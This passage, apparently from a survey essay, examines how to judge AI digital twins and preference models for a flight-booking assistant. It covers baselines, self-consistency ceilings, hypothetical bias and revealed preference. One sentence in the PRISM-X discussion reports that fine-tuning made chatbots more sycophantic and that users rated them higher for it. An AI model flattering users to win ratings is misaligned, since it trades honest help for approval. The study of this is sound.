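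A personal assistant needs more than a good correlation across people, though. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate a feeling at 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5. The second model ranks the two people correctly, but its prediction for each is no more accurate. If an assistant underestimated by $50 the extra amount every traveller would pay for a direct flight, it would still rank the travellers perfectly. But if the user would pay up to $150 extra, it would put her limit at $100 and book her a connecting flight when the direct one cost $110 more.

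### Baselines, ceilings and a worked example

A score means little without a baseline, which is the score an uninformed predictor would get. The weakest baseline is random guessing. A stronger one predicts the most common answer for everyone, and a stronger one still uses demographic facts such as age and income. The choice matters because baseline scores can differ widely. On the General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and predicting the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time.

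The self-consistency ceiling is how well people's own answers agree when someone measures the same preference twice. People misread questions, change their minds, and waver when two options appeal to them equally, so it is unreasonable to expect a model to match a person's answers far better than the person does when asked again.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. In each trial, a person talked to four language models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. One was a standard version of Meta's Llama. Another received a written description of the user. The researchers had fine-tuned a third model on the pooled earlier ratings of all participants, and a fourth on the same ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each individual.

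Kirk and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to play each participant. It received the person's demographic details, a statement of how the person wanted AI to behave, a description of their values and the four conversations. It then ranked the four models as that person would. These simulated users picked the person's real favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. To estimate a ceiling for accuracy, the researchers compared each participant's explicit ranking with the ratings from 0 to 100 that the participant had also given each conversation. The ranking and the ratings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

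The most flattering summary divides the score by the ceiling:

$$\frac{40.1}{68.8} \approx 58\%.$$

By this method a random guesser gets 36%. Measuring how far the simulated users got from chance towards the ceiling gives a random guesser zero, as it should:

$$\frac{40.1 - 25}{68.8 - 25} \approx 34\%.$$

Kendall's tau supports the lower figure. It was 0.22 for the simulated users and 0.57 for people's self-consistency, a ratio of 39%. Tau needs no correction for chance because random guessing scores zero on average.

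In a more realistic version, GPT-4o held the conversations itself before ranking the models. It named the person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, about 17% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Chance may be too low a baseline, though. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report for the final rankings imply that the most popular model came first in roughly a third of trials, so a predictor that always named that model would have done about as well as GPT-4o. Measured from that higher baseline, the 40.1% result covers only about a fifth of the distance to the ceiling.

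Yet the simulated users closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four models, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Errors about individuals largely cancelled out over more than 1,800 trials, and a high correlation is easy to reach with only four models. Such simulations might help a company learn which chatbot people like best, but they would be much less useful to an assistant with one user.

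Individual data also added little when real participants made the choices. After the opening replies, they chose the individually fine-tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the standard one 22.0%, and the one with a written description of the user 17.7%. On the 100-point ratings, pooled fine-tuning gained 4.3 points over the standard model, and individual fine-tuning added only 1.5 more. People were partly rewarding length. Each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57, and the model with the written description gave the shortest replies. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher.

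### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling in PRISM-X compares two measures from the same session, whereas Park and colleagues compare answers to the same questions two weeks apart. This difference could make the PRISM-X ceiling higher or lower. People can remember what they said a few minutes ago, which raises agreement, but rating and ranking are different tasks, and people's answers shift with the form of the question. If a tester picks two measures that agree less often, the ceiling falls and the model's score looks better relative to it. In PRISM-X, people's ratings and their stated willingness to pay agreed on the best model in 72.3% of cases. Agreement between explicit judgements and behaviour, such as which model a person spoke to first, was only about 30% to 39%.

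The ceiling is also not a strict limit. Suppose a user flies direct on 75% of trips with a certain price gap, more or less at random. The chance that two of her choices agree is

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%,$$

but a model that always predicts "direct" is right 75% of the time. It beats her self-consistency by 12.5 points simply because it predicts her usual choice and ignores the exceptions. So a score near or even above the ceiling does not show that the model has found everything there is to know about her.

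### Three tests of digital twins

The best-known result in this area comes from the first version of the study by Park and colleagues. Twins built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The newest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the baselines needed to judge that figure. The two right-hand columns of the table apply the calculations from the PRISM-X example, with the most common answer as the baseline.

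| What the predictor received | Match rate | Divided by the 79.5% ceiling | Share of the distance from baseline to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (commonest answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

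A predictor with no information about anyone scores 75% by the method behind the famous headline figure. Still, the last column shows that with two hours of conversation, the twins closed half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. The self-written paragraph barely improved the predictions, which suggests that assistants relying on a short profile may predict poorly. The improvement seems to come from detail. The twins still scored 67.1% with a random 80% of each transcript removed.

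This performance doesn't require a language model. A conventional machine-learning method scored 72.6% using demographics and each person's other survey answers. However, it had to be trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, while the twins were not.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for such tests. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds and repeated 88 of the questions about two weeks later. The repeated questions came from 16 experiments on judgement and a survey in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Each twin received one person's other answers and predicted that person's answers to the repeated questions. The twins scored about 72% on the closeness measure, while people's agreement with their own earlier answers was 81.7%. Dividing the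 first figure by the second gives the headline figure of 88%. Peng and colleagues point out that this first test did not compare the twins with twins built from demographics alone.

Peng and colleagues made that comparison in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, from views on hiring by algorithm to willingness to share a news article. The participants and their twins came from *Twin-2K-500*, and the language model was GPT-4.1.

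| What the twin received | Accuracy (closeness) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers as well as their demographic details improved accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation across people rose, though only to a weak 0.20, so the extra answers carried some information about how people differ. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

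### Why the headlines differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the scores are calculated, so favourable and sceptical accounts of the same data can both be accurate. For example, if we divide the accuracy of the 0.748 twins by the 81.7% self-consistency ceiling from Toubia and colleagues, they score 92%, which is higher than either of the famous results. By the same calculation, twins with only demographic details score 91% and random answers score 77%. These figures are only an illustration, because the ceiling comes from different questions.

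Arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because the gain over demographics was 12 percentage points for Park and colleagues and practically nothing for Peng and colleagues. One likely reason is that the tests covered different things. The General Social Survey is largely about opinions and circumstances that came up in the interviews, while the 19 new studies often covered matters far from anything in the twin's data, such as the creativity of an idea. The measures also differ, and exact matches on survey answers leave more room for improvement than a closeness score on which random answers already get 0.629. The newer model may also be better at using the data it receives. With full data, the twins based on Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the person they modeled 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, the reverse of the pattern Peng and colleagues found.

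The rich data failed in one test even for Park and colleagues. Participants played five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with full data were off by 0.29 on average, those with demographics by 0.27, and the sample average by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The twins tended to choose what would earn the most money, regardless of the data they had about the person's life.

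These games are closer than any survey question to what a purchasing assistant has to predict, so the failure is troubling. But in Ellis and Huang's experiment, people's earlier choices between similar lotteries did improve predictions of their choices when money was at stake. What the data is about may matter more than how much of it there is. Zhang and Ma found something similar with personality questionnaires, where using only the most relevant answers worked nearly as well as using everything they had about the person. For the flight assistant, this suggests that twenty past bookings would be more useful than the user's life story.

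### Good averages and unusual people

A model can have a low average error and still fail to predict individuals. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. They compared the resulting scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with each person's real scores.

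For openness to experience, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50. Drawing scores at random from a large population survey gave 0.68, so the posts appeared to help. But two smaller models had an error of only 0.47 without reading any posts. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, and a model that assumes everyone is fairly open will be nearly right about most of them. (Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, since always guessing the population average usually gives a smaller error.)

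Di Cursi and colleagues divided the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The posts helped in some cases, particularly with GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness, but more text did not reliably improve the predictions. The models were old by 2026 standards and the sample was small, so current systems may make larger or smaller errors.

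A developer can apply the same method to a flight assistant by scoring it separately on the trips where the user did what most travellers would do and on the trips where she didn't. Suppose 80 of her 100 trips are of the first kind, and the assistant correctly predicts her choices on all of those and none of the rest. Its match rate is 80%, even though it has learned nothing about her in particular.

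### Answering only when confident

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of data captures a person completely, so any assistant will sometimes be wrong. It can reduce the damage by acting only on the predictions it is most confident in. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for people who answer surveys for a living. GPT-4o received a worker's demographic details and answers to three surveys, then predicted the worker's answers to 43 further questions. The system filled in an answer if GPT-4o gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the worker. To check the automatic answers, the 88 workers in the study answered those questions too, and saw GPT-4o's answer only afterwards.

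The system answered 51.1% of the questions. Its average error on these was 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.22 over all questions, which implies about 1.5 on the questions it did not answer. The model was therefore more accurate on the questions where it was more confident. But an average error of almost one point is large for answers that the system would submit in someone's name, and the answered questions may have included many that nearly everyone answers alike. A baseline for only the answered questions would show how much of the improvement came from information about the worker.

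The right threshold for buying without asking depends on what a mistake costs compared with an interruption. Suppose that a wrong nonrefundable ticket costs the user $110, and that interrupting her costs the equivalent of $5. The assistant should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above $5/110$, or about 4.5%, which means buying without asking only when it is more than 95% sure. This works only if its probabilities are well calibrated. An overconfident assistant that assigns a 98% probability to predictions that are right 60% of the time would buy without asking. The weights fitted to the user's eight bookings gave the direct flight a probability of 62%, so on that evidence the assistant should ask her.

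## Hypothetical answers and choices with real consequences

Most digital-twin scores compare a prediction with a survey answer that has no consequences for the person who gives it. (The economic games that Park and colleagues ran for real money were an exception.) A user who tells a researcher that she would pay $150 extra to fly direct doesn't have to pay it. Hypothetical bias is the systematic gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice takes effect. Because of this gap, an assistant could use a preference model that predicts all of her stated choices correctly and still buy her the wrong ticket.

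Much of the research comes from economists who wanted to value things that nobody sells. Valuing such things became urgent after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to work out how much cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife was worth, as Crane recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018).

### How far stated and actual spending differ

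In a typical experiment, researchers ask one group what they would pay for something, let another group buy it with real money, and divide the first group's average by the second's. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated what things were worth to them by a factor of about 3.

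Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) checked those data in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* and found that some of the conclusions depended on a few extreme values. One study had measured the hypothetical and actual values with different methods, so its enormous ratios may have had little to do with hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues therefore included only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. Penn and Hu (2018) later assembled a much larger set in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, and Crane reports their overall result.

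| Meta-analysis | Studies | Stated value divided by actual value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | About 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | Mean 2.60, median 1.35, range 0.76 to 25.08 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | Almost 2 overall |

The middle row shows why a single ratio is misleading. Half of the comparisons had a ratio of 1.35 or less, and a few huge ones pulled up the mean. Applied to the user's $150, the median implies a real limit of $111, the ratio of 2 implies $75, and the mean of 2.60 implies $58. In the invented search, the direct flight cost $110 more than the cheapest ticket, so the assistant would buy it only if it used the median. None of these figures describes her, since they are averages over other people buying other things.

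Murphy and colleagues also concluded that the ratio rises with the amount stated. Their simplest equation converts a stated $7.18 into an actual $3.89 (a ratio of 1.84) and a stated $26.55 into $10.24 (a ratio of 2.59). The estimates are unreliable for small sums. The paper gives a ratio of essentially 1 for a stated $10, but the simplest equation gives about 2. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on which variables the model includes, because there is no theory of hypothetical bias to guide the choice.

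The "actual" values used to check hypothetical answers often come from experiments rather than daily life. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues reviewed studies in which people choose between described options, such as two routes with different tolls. Thirty-nine comparisons checked hypothetical answers against another experiment in which the choices had some consequence. Only seven used choices people made in their daily lives without an observer affecting what they did. Hu told Crane that, for this reason, the twofold gap might be an underestimate.

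The bias can also run towards understatement. Haghani and colleagues deliberately define it without a direction, and one of the definitions they collect comes from transport research, where most studies find that people value saved travel time much less in surveys than their real trips imply. The user who says "cheapest" and then pays to avoid a layover fits that pattern. A developer who had read only the three meta-analyses would scale down that user's stated limit, which was already too low.

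Asking what someone would accept, instead of what they would pay, may produce less bias. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) reviews earlier work and reports little or no bias in most studies of selling prices. Penn and Hu also ran a field experiment with containers of honey and found no significant difference between hypothetical and real selling prices. Selling honey is very different from changing flights, but if the result carries over to travel, an assistant negotiating over a cancelled flight could put more trust in "I'd take a later departure for a $200 voucher" than in "I'd pay $200 more to leave earlier".

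### When the averages agree

A preference model has to predict how choices change when a price or a layover changes, and hypothetical answers can get this wrong even when they get the average right. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) makes this point about experiments in general. Even if a group's average answer is the same with real and hypothetical stakes, a change in conditions may have a different effect under each.

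Suppose the user chooses the direct flight for 60% of trips, both in her answers and in her bookings. In her answers, the share is 65% when the direct flight costs $100 extra and 55% when it costs $200 extra. In her bookings, the shares are 85% and 35%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each set gives a price weight of 0.42 per $100 from the answers and 2.35 from the bookings. When the direct flight costs $300 extra, the model fitted to her answers predicts she will choose it 45% of the time, and the model fitted to her bookings predicts 5%.

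*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares five field studies of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) with hypothetical versions of them, using four kinds of scenario for each study. Across the resulting 20 experiments, with 16,114 participants, the hypothetical answers nearly always gave the right direction for the effect, but the estimates of its size varied widely. A developer could therefore rely on a questionnaire to learn whether a free checked bag makes the user more likely to pick a fare, but not how much more likely.

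### Why an answer can differ from a choice

The simplest explanation is that people don't have to pay for a hypothetical choice. According to Haghani and colleagues, they therefore have little reason to think about their budget or compare the options carefully. Some people also have a reason to mislead. For example, drivers who oppose a new toll road may reject every toll route in a survey, and a traveller who suspects that airlines will see her answers has good reason to say that she would never pay more than the cheapest fare.

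People may also answer in a way that makes them look good. Haghani and colleagues expect this mainly where a choice has a moral side, such as protecting the environment, so it could affect answers to a question about paying extra to offset a flight's emissions. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) compared real and imaginary money in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Among 1,195 people who played online for a real or imaginary £1, the hypothetical decisions were more uniform because they clustered around an equal split. The researchers had expected real money to make decisions more uniform. The result was the same with £5 and 308 people. This fits a wish to appear fair, although people might also pick the equal split because it requires no thought.

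A third cause would remain even if everyone were honest and careful. People predict poorly what they will want in a physical or emotional state that they are not in at the time, which psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap. A user answering questions on her sofa may underestimate how much she will hate the seventh hour in a departure lounge. Haghani and colleagues suggest testing for this by putting people closer to the real situation, for example by asking about self-driving cars just after a test drive. An assistant could do something similar by asking about layovers on the day the user returns from a trip with a long one. (Whether her view on that day is the better one is another matter.)

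### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Even when a choice has consequences, people's answers can depend on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between paired bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with more to win, and later bid for each bet separately. People often chose the bet with the better chance but bid more for the other.

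Lichtenstein and Slovic afterwards interviewed a student who had done this. The two bets were worth almost the same on average. For Bet A the calculation is

$$\tfrac{11}{36}\times 1600 - \tfrac{25}{36}\times 150 \approx 385 \text{ points.}$$

| | Win | Lose | Average result | The student's three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
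| Bet B | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose Bet B over Bet A all three times, yet all his bids for A were higher than his bids for B. If he were willing to trade at his own figures, someone could take points from him indefinitely. For example, if he owned Bet A, he would swap it for B, which he prefers, then sell B for 400 points and buy A back for 550, leaving him with the bet he started with and 150 fewer points.

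Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by suggesting that people work out a bid by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. The student's figures fit this explanation well. He bid the full prize for Bet B. For Bet A he came down from 1,600 to an average of 567, which is still far above the bet's expected value.

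Preference reversal is a separate problem from hypothetical bias, because it persists when people are paid by results. Some participants in 1971 played the bets for real, and in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals again in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

For the flight assistant, this means "How much extra would you pay to fly direct?" and "Which of these two tickets would you take?" may produce contradictory rankings. A developer who builds a model from answers to the first question and tests it on more answers to that question could report a high match rate and still have an assistant that buys the wrong tickets. The test should use the second question, since buying a ticket means picking from a list. Data from Murphy and colleagues provide some support for this, as hypothetical bias was smaller in studies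 that asked people to choose than in studies that asked them to name a sum.

Many psychologists and economists conclude more broadly that people often have no ranking ready when asked and construct one on the spot, guided by whatever the question makes prominent. A constructed preference can look stable afterwards. Haghani and colleagues describe coherent arbitrariness, the idea that a person's first choice may be close to random but influences later ones. Suppose the user had no view on layovers until a questionnaire asked about them, answered "under two hours" more or less at random, and then kept to it. Her answers would agree with each other, so her self-consistency ceiling would be high, and a model built from the first half of the questionnaire would predict the second half well. If the first question had led her to say "under four hours" instead, a model using that rule would have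 scored just as well.

This doesn't show that all preferences are arbitrary. The student's two bets differed by only about one point in average value, so the wording could easily change which one the student preferred. No wording is likely to make the user prefer a nine-hour layover to a direct flight at the same price. But she may not decide whether $110 is too much to pay for the direct flight until someone asks her.

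### Giving answers consequences

One remedy is to carry out one of the user's choices. The tester asks the user to pick a ticket in each of 20 versions of a trip she is going to take, with different prices and layovers, then draws one version at random and books the ticket she picked for it. She doesn't know which version will count, so a careless answer to any of them could leave her with a flight she dislikes. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment used this method.

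The method weakens the incentive, because each answer counts only one time in 20. If a careless answer would get her a ticket that is worse by $40, it costs her $2 on average. The method also assumes that she treats each question as if it were the only one, and some people may not. The person mentioned earlier takes a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but switches when the chances are 25% and 20%. Paying out one question in four turns the first pair of chances into the second. Someone with these preferences who thinks about the experiment as a whole would then choose the chance of the larger prize, though she would take the sure one if it were the only question.

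Asking for a price needs a different method, since a user who has to pay whatever she names will name too little. The researchers Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised a solution in 1964. For the direct flight it works like this:

1. The tester asks for the most that the user would pay to fly direct instead of taking the connecting flight. She says $120.
2. The tester draws a price at random, say between $0 and $300. Her answer has no influence on it.
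3. If the price is $120 or less, she gets the direct flight and pays the price drawn, which may be much lower than $120.
4. If the price is above $120, she takes the connecting flight and pays nothing extra.

If $120 is what the direct flight is really worth to her, she can't do better by naming another figure. Naming $160 changes the outcome only when the price falls between $120 and $160, and then she pays more than the flight is worth to her. Naming $80 changes it only when the price falls between $80 and $120, and then she misses a bargain. With $v$ for the true value and $b$ for her answer, the average cost of misstating it is

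$$\frac{(b-v)^2}{2\times 300}.$$

An error of $40 costs her $2.67 on average, and an error of $20 costs 67 cents, so the procedure rewards honesty but gives her little reason to work out whether her limit is $120 or $140. It is also hard to explain, and a user who mistakes it for ordinary haggling will name a price below her limit. Because she has to name a price, her answer may still start from the most prominent number, as the student's bids did.

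Crane reports how much three other, less costly remedies reduced the gap in Penn and Hu's data. Cheap talk, which means telling people that others tend to overstate their spending and asking them not to, reduced it by 41%. Emphasising that the answers matter reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they are of each answer reduced it by 99%. Cheap talk could widen the gap for the flight user, who understates what she will pay. Emphasising that answers matter suits an assistant well, because a user who is asked "Shall I book this one?" knows that her answer has an effect.

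The 99% for certainty questions describes averages, not predictions about individuals. In the usual version, the researcher counts a "yes" only if the person is sufficiently sure of it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy a lounge pass, and 30 of those 60 do. If the researcher counts only people who rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, and exactly 30 remain, predicted sales match actual sales. But if only 20 of those 30 buy, the method is wrong about ten people who were sure and didn't buy, and about ten who were unsure and did. The number of wrong predictions has fallen from 30 to 20, a reduction of a third rather than 99%. These errors matter to an assistant with one user, though a company planning its stock can ignore them because they cancel out in the total. The researcher also needs data on real purchases to set the cut-off, since 8 was chosen because it gives the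 right total.

Haghani and colleagues recommend that researchers use at least one such method as standard practice. They also point out that real payments are often impossible. A tester cannot hold someone to their choice of a car or a new railway line.

### Predicting a patient's choice

The same difficulty is more serious in medicine. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors commonly ask a relative, called a surrogate, which treatment the patient would have chosen. Nobody can check the answer against the patient's own choice at that moment.

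Researchers have had to test surrogates on hypothetical cases instead. They ask patients who can still answer whether they would want, for example, resuscitation after a severe stroke, and ask the surrogates to predict the replies. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand. How much of the 68% reflects knowledge of the patient depends on the baseline accuracy of guessing the most common choice, which is high when most people would choose the same thing.

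The patients' own answers change as well. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older people in better health, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. This is consistent with the empathy gap, since people who are already ill have less to imagine. An old advance directive is therefore weaker evidence if its author was healthy at the time and asked for every treatment.

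Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a statistical aid in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in which circumstances, and work out how the answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion. For a patient who cannot answer, the predictor would give the probability that someone like her would want a given treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would adapt a language model to material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions, creating a digital twin used only to predict her treatment preferences.

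Critics object that predicting a patient's choice from other people's answers does not respect her as an individual. If 80% of women of her age and faith would refuse a ventilator, that is not her own reason for refusing one. Defenders reply that the purpose of asking a surrogate is to give the patient the treatment she would have chosen, and that if a statistic achieves this more often than a relative does, it serves her wishes better. The personal version partly meets the objection because it relies on what she herself wrote and did, but it reduces her privacy, and her emails may not mention ventilators.

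Another objection is that patients care about who decides as well as the outcome. Someone may want her husband to make the decision even if a program would guess her wishes more accurately. This is a good argument against replacing families with a program, but a much weaker one against giving the husband a prediction to consider. People could also say in advance whether they want a prediction used.

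Neither reply addresses the problem of using hypothetical answers to measure accuracy. A predictor built from and tested on such answers could be highly accurate by that measure and still share all their errors. If healthy people underestimate how tolerable life with a disability would be, the predictor will reproduce that mistake, and will do so more faithfully as its match rate rises. Asking patients who recover whether they are glad of the treatment they received could help, but the sample would be badly skewed because it would leave out those who died.

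### Choosing between whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied which lives people would prefer, a question on which a model's answers can only be checked against hypothetical choices. They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, describing a person's work, family, hobbies, income and death. They randomly varied details such as income and age at death (60 to 90). Participants read pairs of stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. Before the human results were public, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American.

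| Comparison | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 thus predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues caution against reading this as a sign that the model knows people better than they know themselves, and use a simple model of error to explain why. Suppose that people answer at random a fraction $q$ of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference. Two answers by the same person are then linked only if neither is random, so

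$$(1-q)^2 = 0.489, \qquad q \approx 0.30.$$

People behaved as if 30% of their answers were random, compared with 6% to 9% for GPT-5.4. This noise is part of the reason one participant's choice is a poor predictor of another's. The error model also implies that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the more popular story in a pair, but random answers reduce its share of observed choices to about 71%. A predictor that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore be right about 71% of the time without any information about the individual, and GPT-5.4 came close to that.

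The 30% figure depends on the assumption that preferences stay fixed for four weeks. Someone who changed her mind, or formed her preference anew each time, also counts as answering at random.

The study also tested trade-offs by dividing the effect of each detail by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its implied values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better, but its values differed from the human ones by 50% to 150%. People also slightly favoured one position on the screen, while GPT-5.4, when answering directly, favoured the other about five times as strongly.

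Abdel Haq and colleagues claim that a language model's choices can carry useful statistical information about a population's preferences. They don't claim that the model understands anyone, and they write that they can't establish that it reveals the preferences of specific individuals. They tried to capture individual differences by giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then adding answers to eight questions on subjects such as risk, work and longevity. Neither step meaningfully improved the results. This is discouraging for a patient preference predictor based on such characteristics, although religion or age may affect choices between treatments in ways that they don't affect choices between life stories.

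None of the incentive methods could help here, because nobody can draw one of the answers at random and give the participant that life. Abdel Haq and colleagues offered 25 cents for each correct answer to questions about the stories, which rewarded careful reading but not truthful preferences. They argue that behaviour would be no better a measure. For instance, workers in dangerous jobs are an unusual group, so their pay is a poor guide to how most people value a longer life. Someone who considers life priceless may also forget to fasten a seatbelt. They acknowledge that the agreement between people and GPT-5.4 might come partly from shared biases.

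## When what people say and what they do disagree

Because hypothetical answers can mislead, a developer might test the preference model only against what the user does and ignore what she says. Economists have a theory for this called revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Most economists then thought utility was unmeasurable, and Samuelson wanted to replace it with conditions on observable choices. But the programme ended up producing methods for constructing utility functions from choices, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict choices in new situations, much as the flight assistant does with its weights on price and stops.

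### Two bookings that no ranking could produce

The theory includes a test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who chooses X when Y is also available must never choose Y alone from a set that includes X. Suppose the user makes these two bookings in the same week:

| Tickets listed | Ticket she buys |
|---|---|
| $345 with a two-hour layover, $420 direct | $420 direct |
| $310 with a nine-hour layover, $345 with a two-hour layover, $420 direct | $345 with a two-hour layover |

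She chose the direct flight over the two-hour layover in the first booking and did the reverse in the second. No single ranking is consistent with both choices, so her bookings fail the test. She didn't buy the $310 ticket either time, but its presence seems to have changed how she compared the other two, perhaps by making $420 look extravagant.

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the methods of economics, sets out the theorem that leads economists to value the axiom. If a person's choices from every possible set of options satisfy the axiom, then some complete ranking without cycles accounts for all of them, and she always picks a top-ranked option from the set. Choices from every possible set are a demanding requirement. Suppose the user has only seen these tickets in pairs, and took $310 over $345, $345 over $420, and $420 over $310. She has faced no pair twice,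 so she hasn't broken the axiom, yet her choices form a circle. A search listing all three tickets would expose this, because whichever one she took, she would be rejecting one she had earlier chosen over it. An assistant with only eight bookings could easily have a record that satisfies the axiom but fits no ranking.

Failing the test isn't always a fault, either. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post about how an AI system might infer what people want, gives two examples. In an old joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. In the other example, a guest takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If someone else had already taken the largest, she would leave the piece she now takes and choose a smaller one. Morgenbesser and the guest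 break the axiom in the same way, but only Morgenbesser is being silly, and we can tell because we know what the guest is trying to do. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more generally that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

The axiom doesn't help with the flight user's main inconsistency. If she always flew direct and always said "cheapest", her bookings and her answers could each pass the test on their own. They fail only when pooled, because she then picks both the $420 and the $310 ticket from the same three. A strict follower of Samuelson would discard the answers and keep the bookings, but the axiom is no basis for choosing between the two records.

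### Choosing with mistaken beliefs

Supporters of revealed preference disagree about what the theorem's ranking represents. Sen (1973), in a passage of *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* quoted in the chapter on economic methods, based the approach on the assumption that choices reveal an underlying preference. Others hold that there is no underlying preference, a view Beck calls behaviourism. On this view, saying that the user prefers direct flights just describes a pattern in what she books.

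Critics object that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck credits the argument to Rosenberg and to Hausman, who concluded in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Beck's chapter illustrates the problem with *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when he could have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, we would have to conclude that he preferred death to eloping.

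The same thing can happen on a travel website. Suppose the user misses the $345 ticket with the two-hour layover while scrolling, and believes the only alternative to flying direct is a nine-hour wait. When she pays $420 for the direct flight, an observer who knows the full list will infer that she prefers it to the two-hour layover, although she never compared them.

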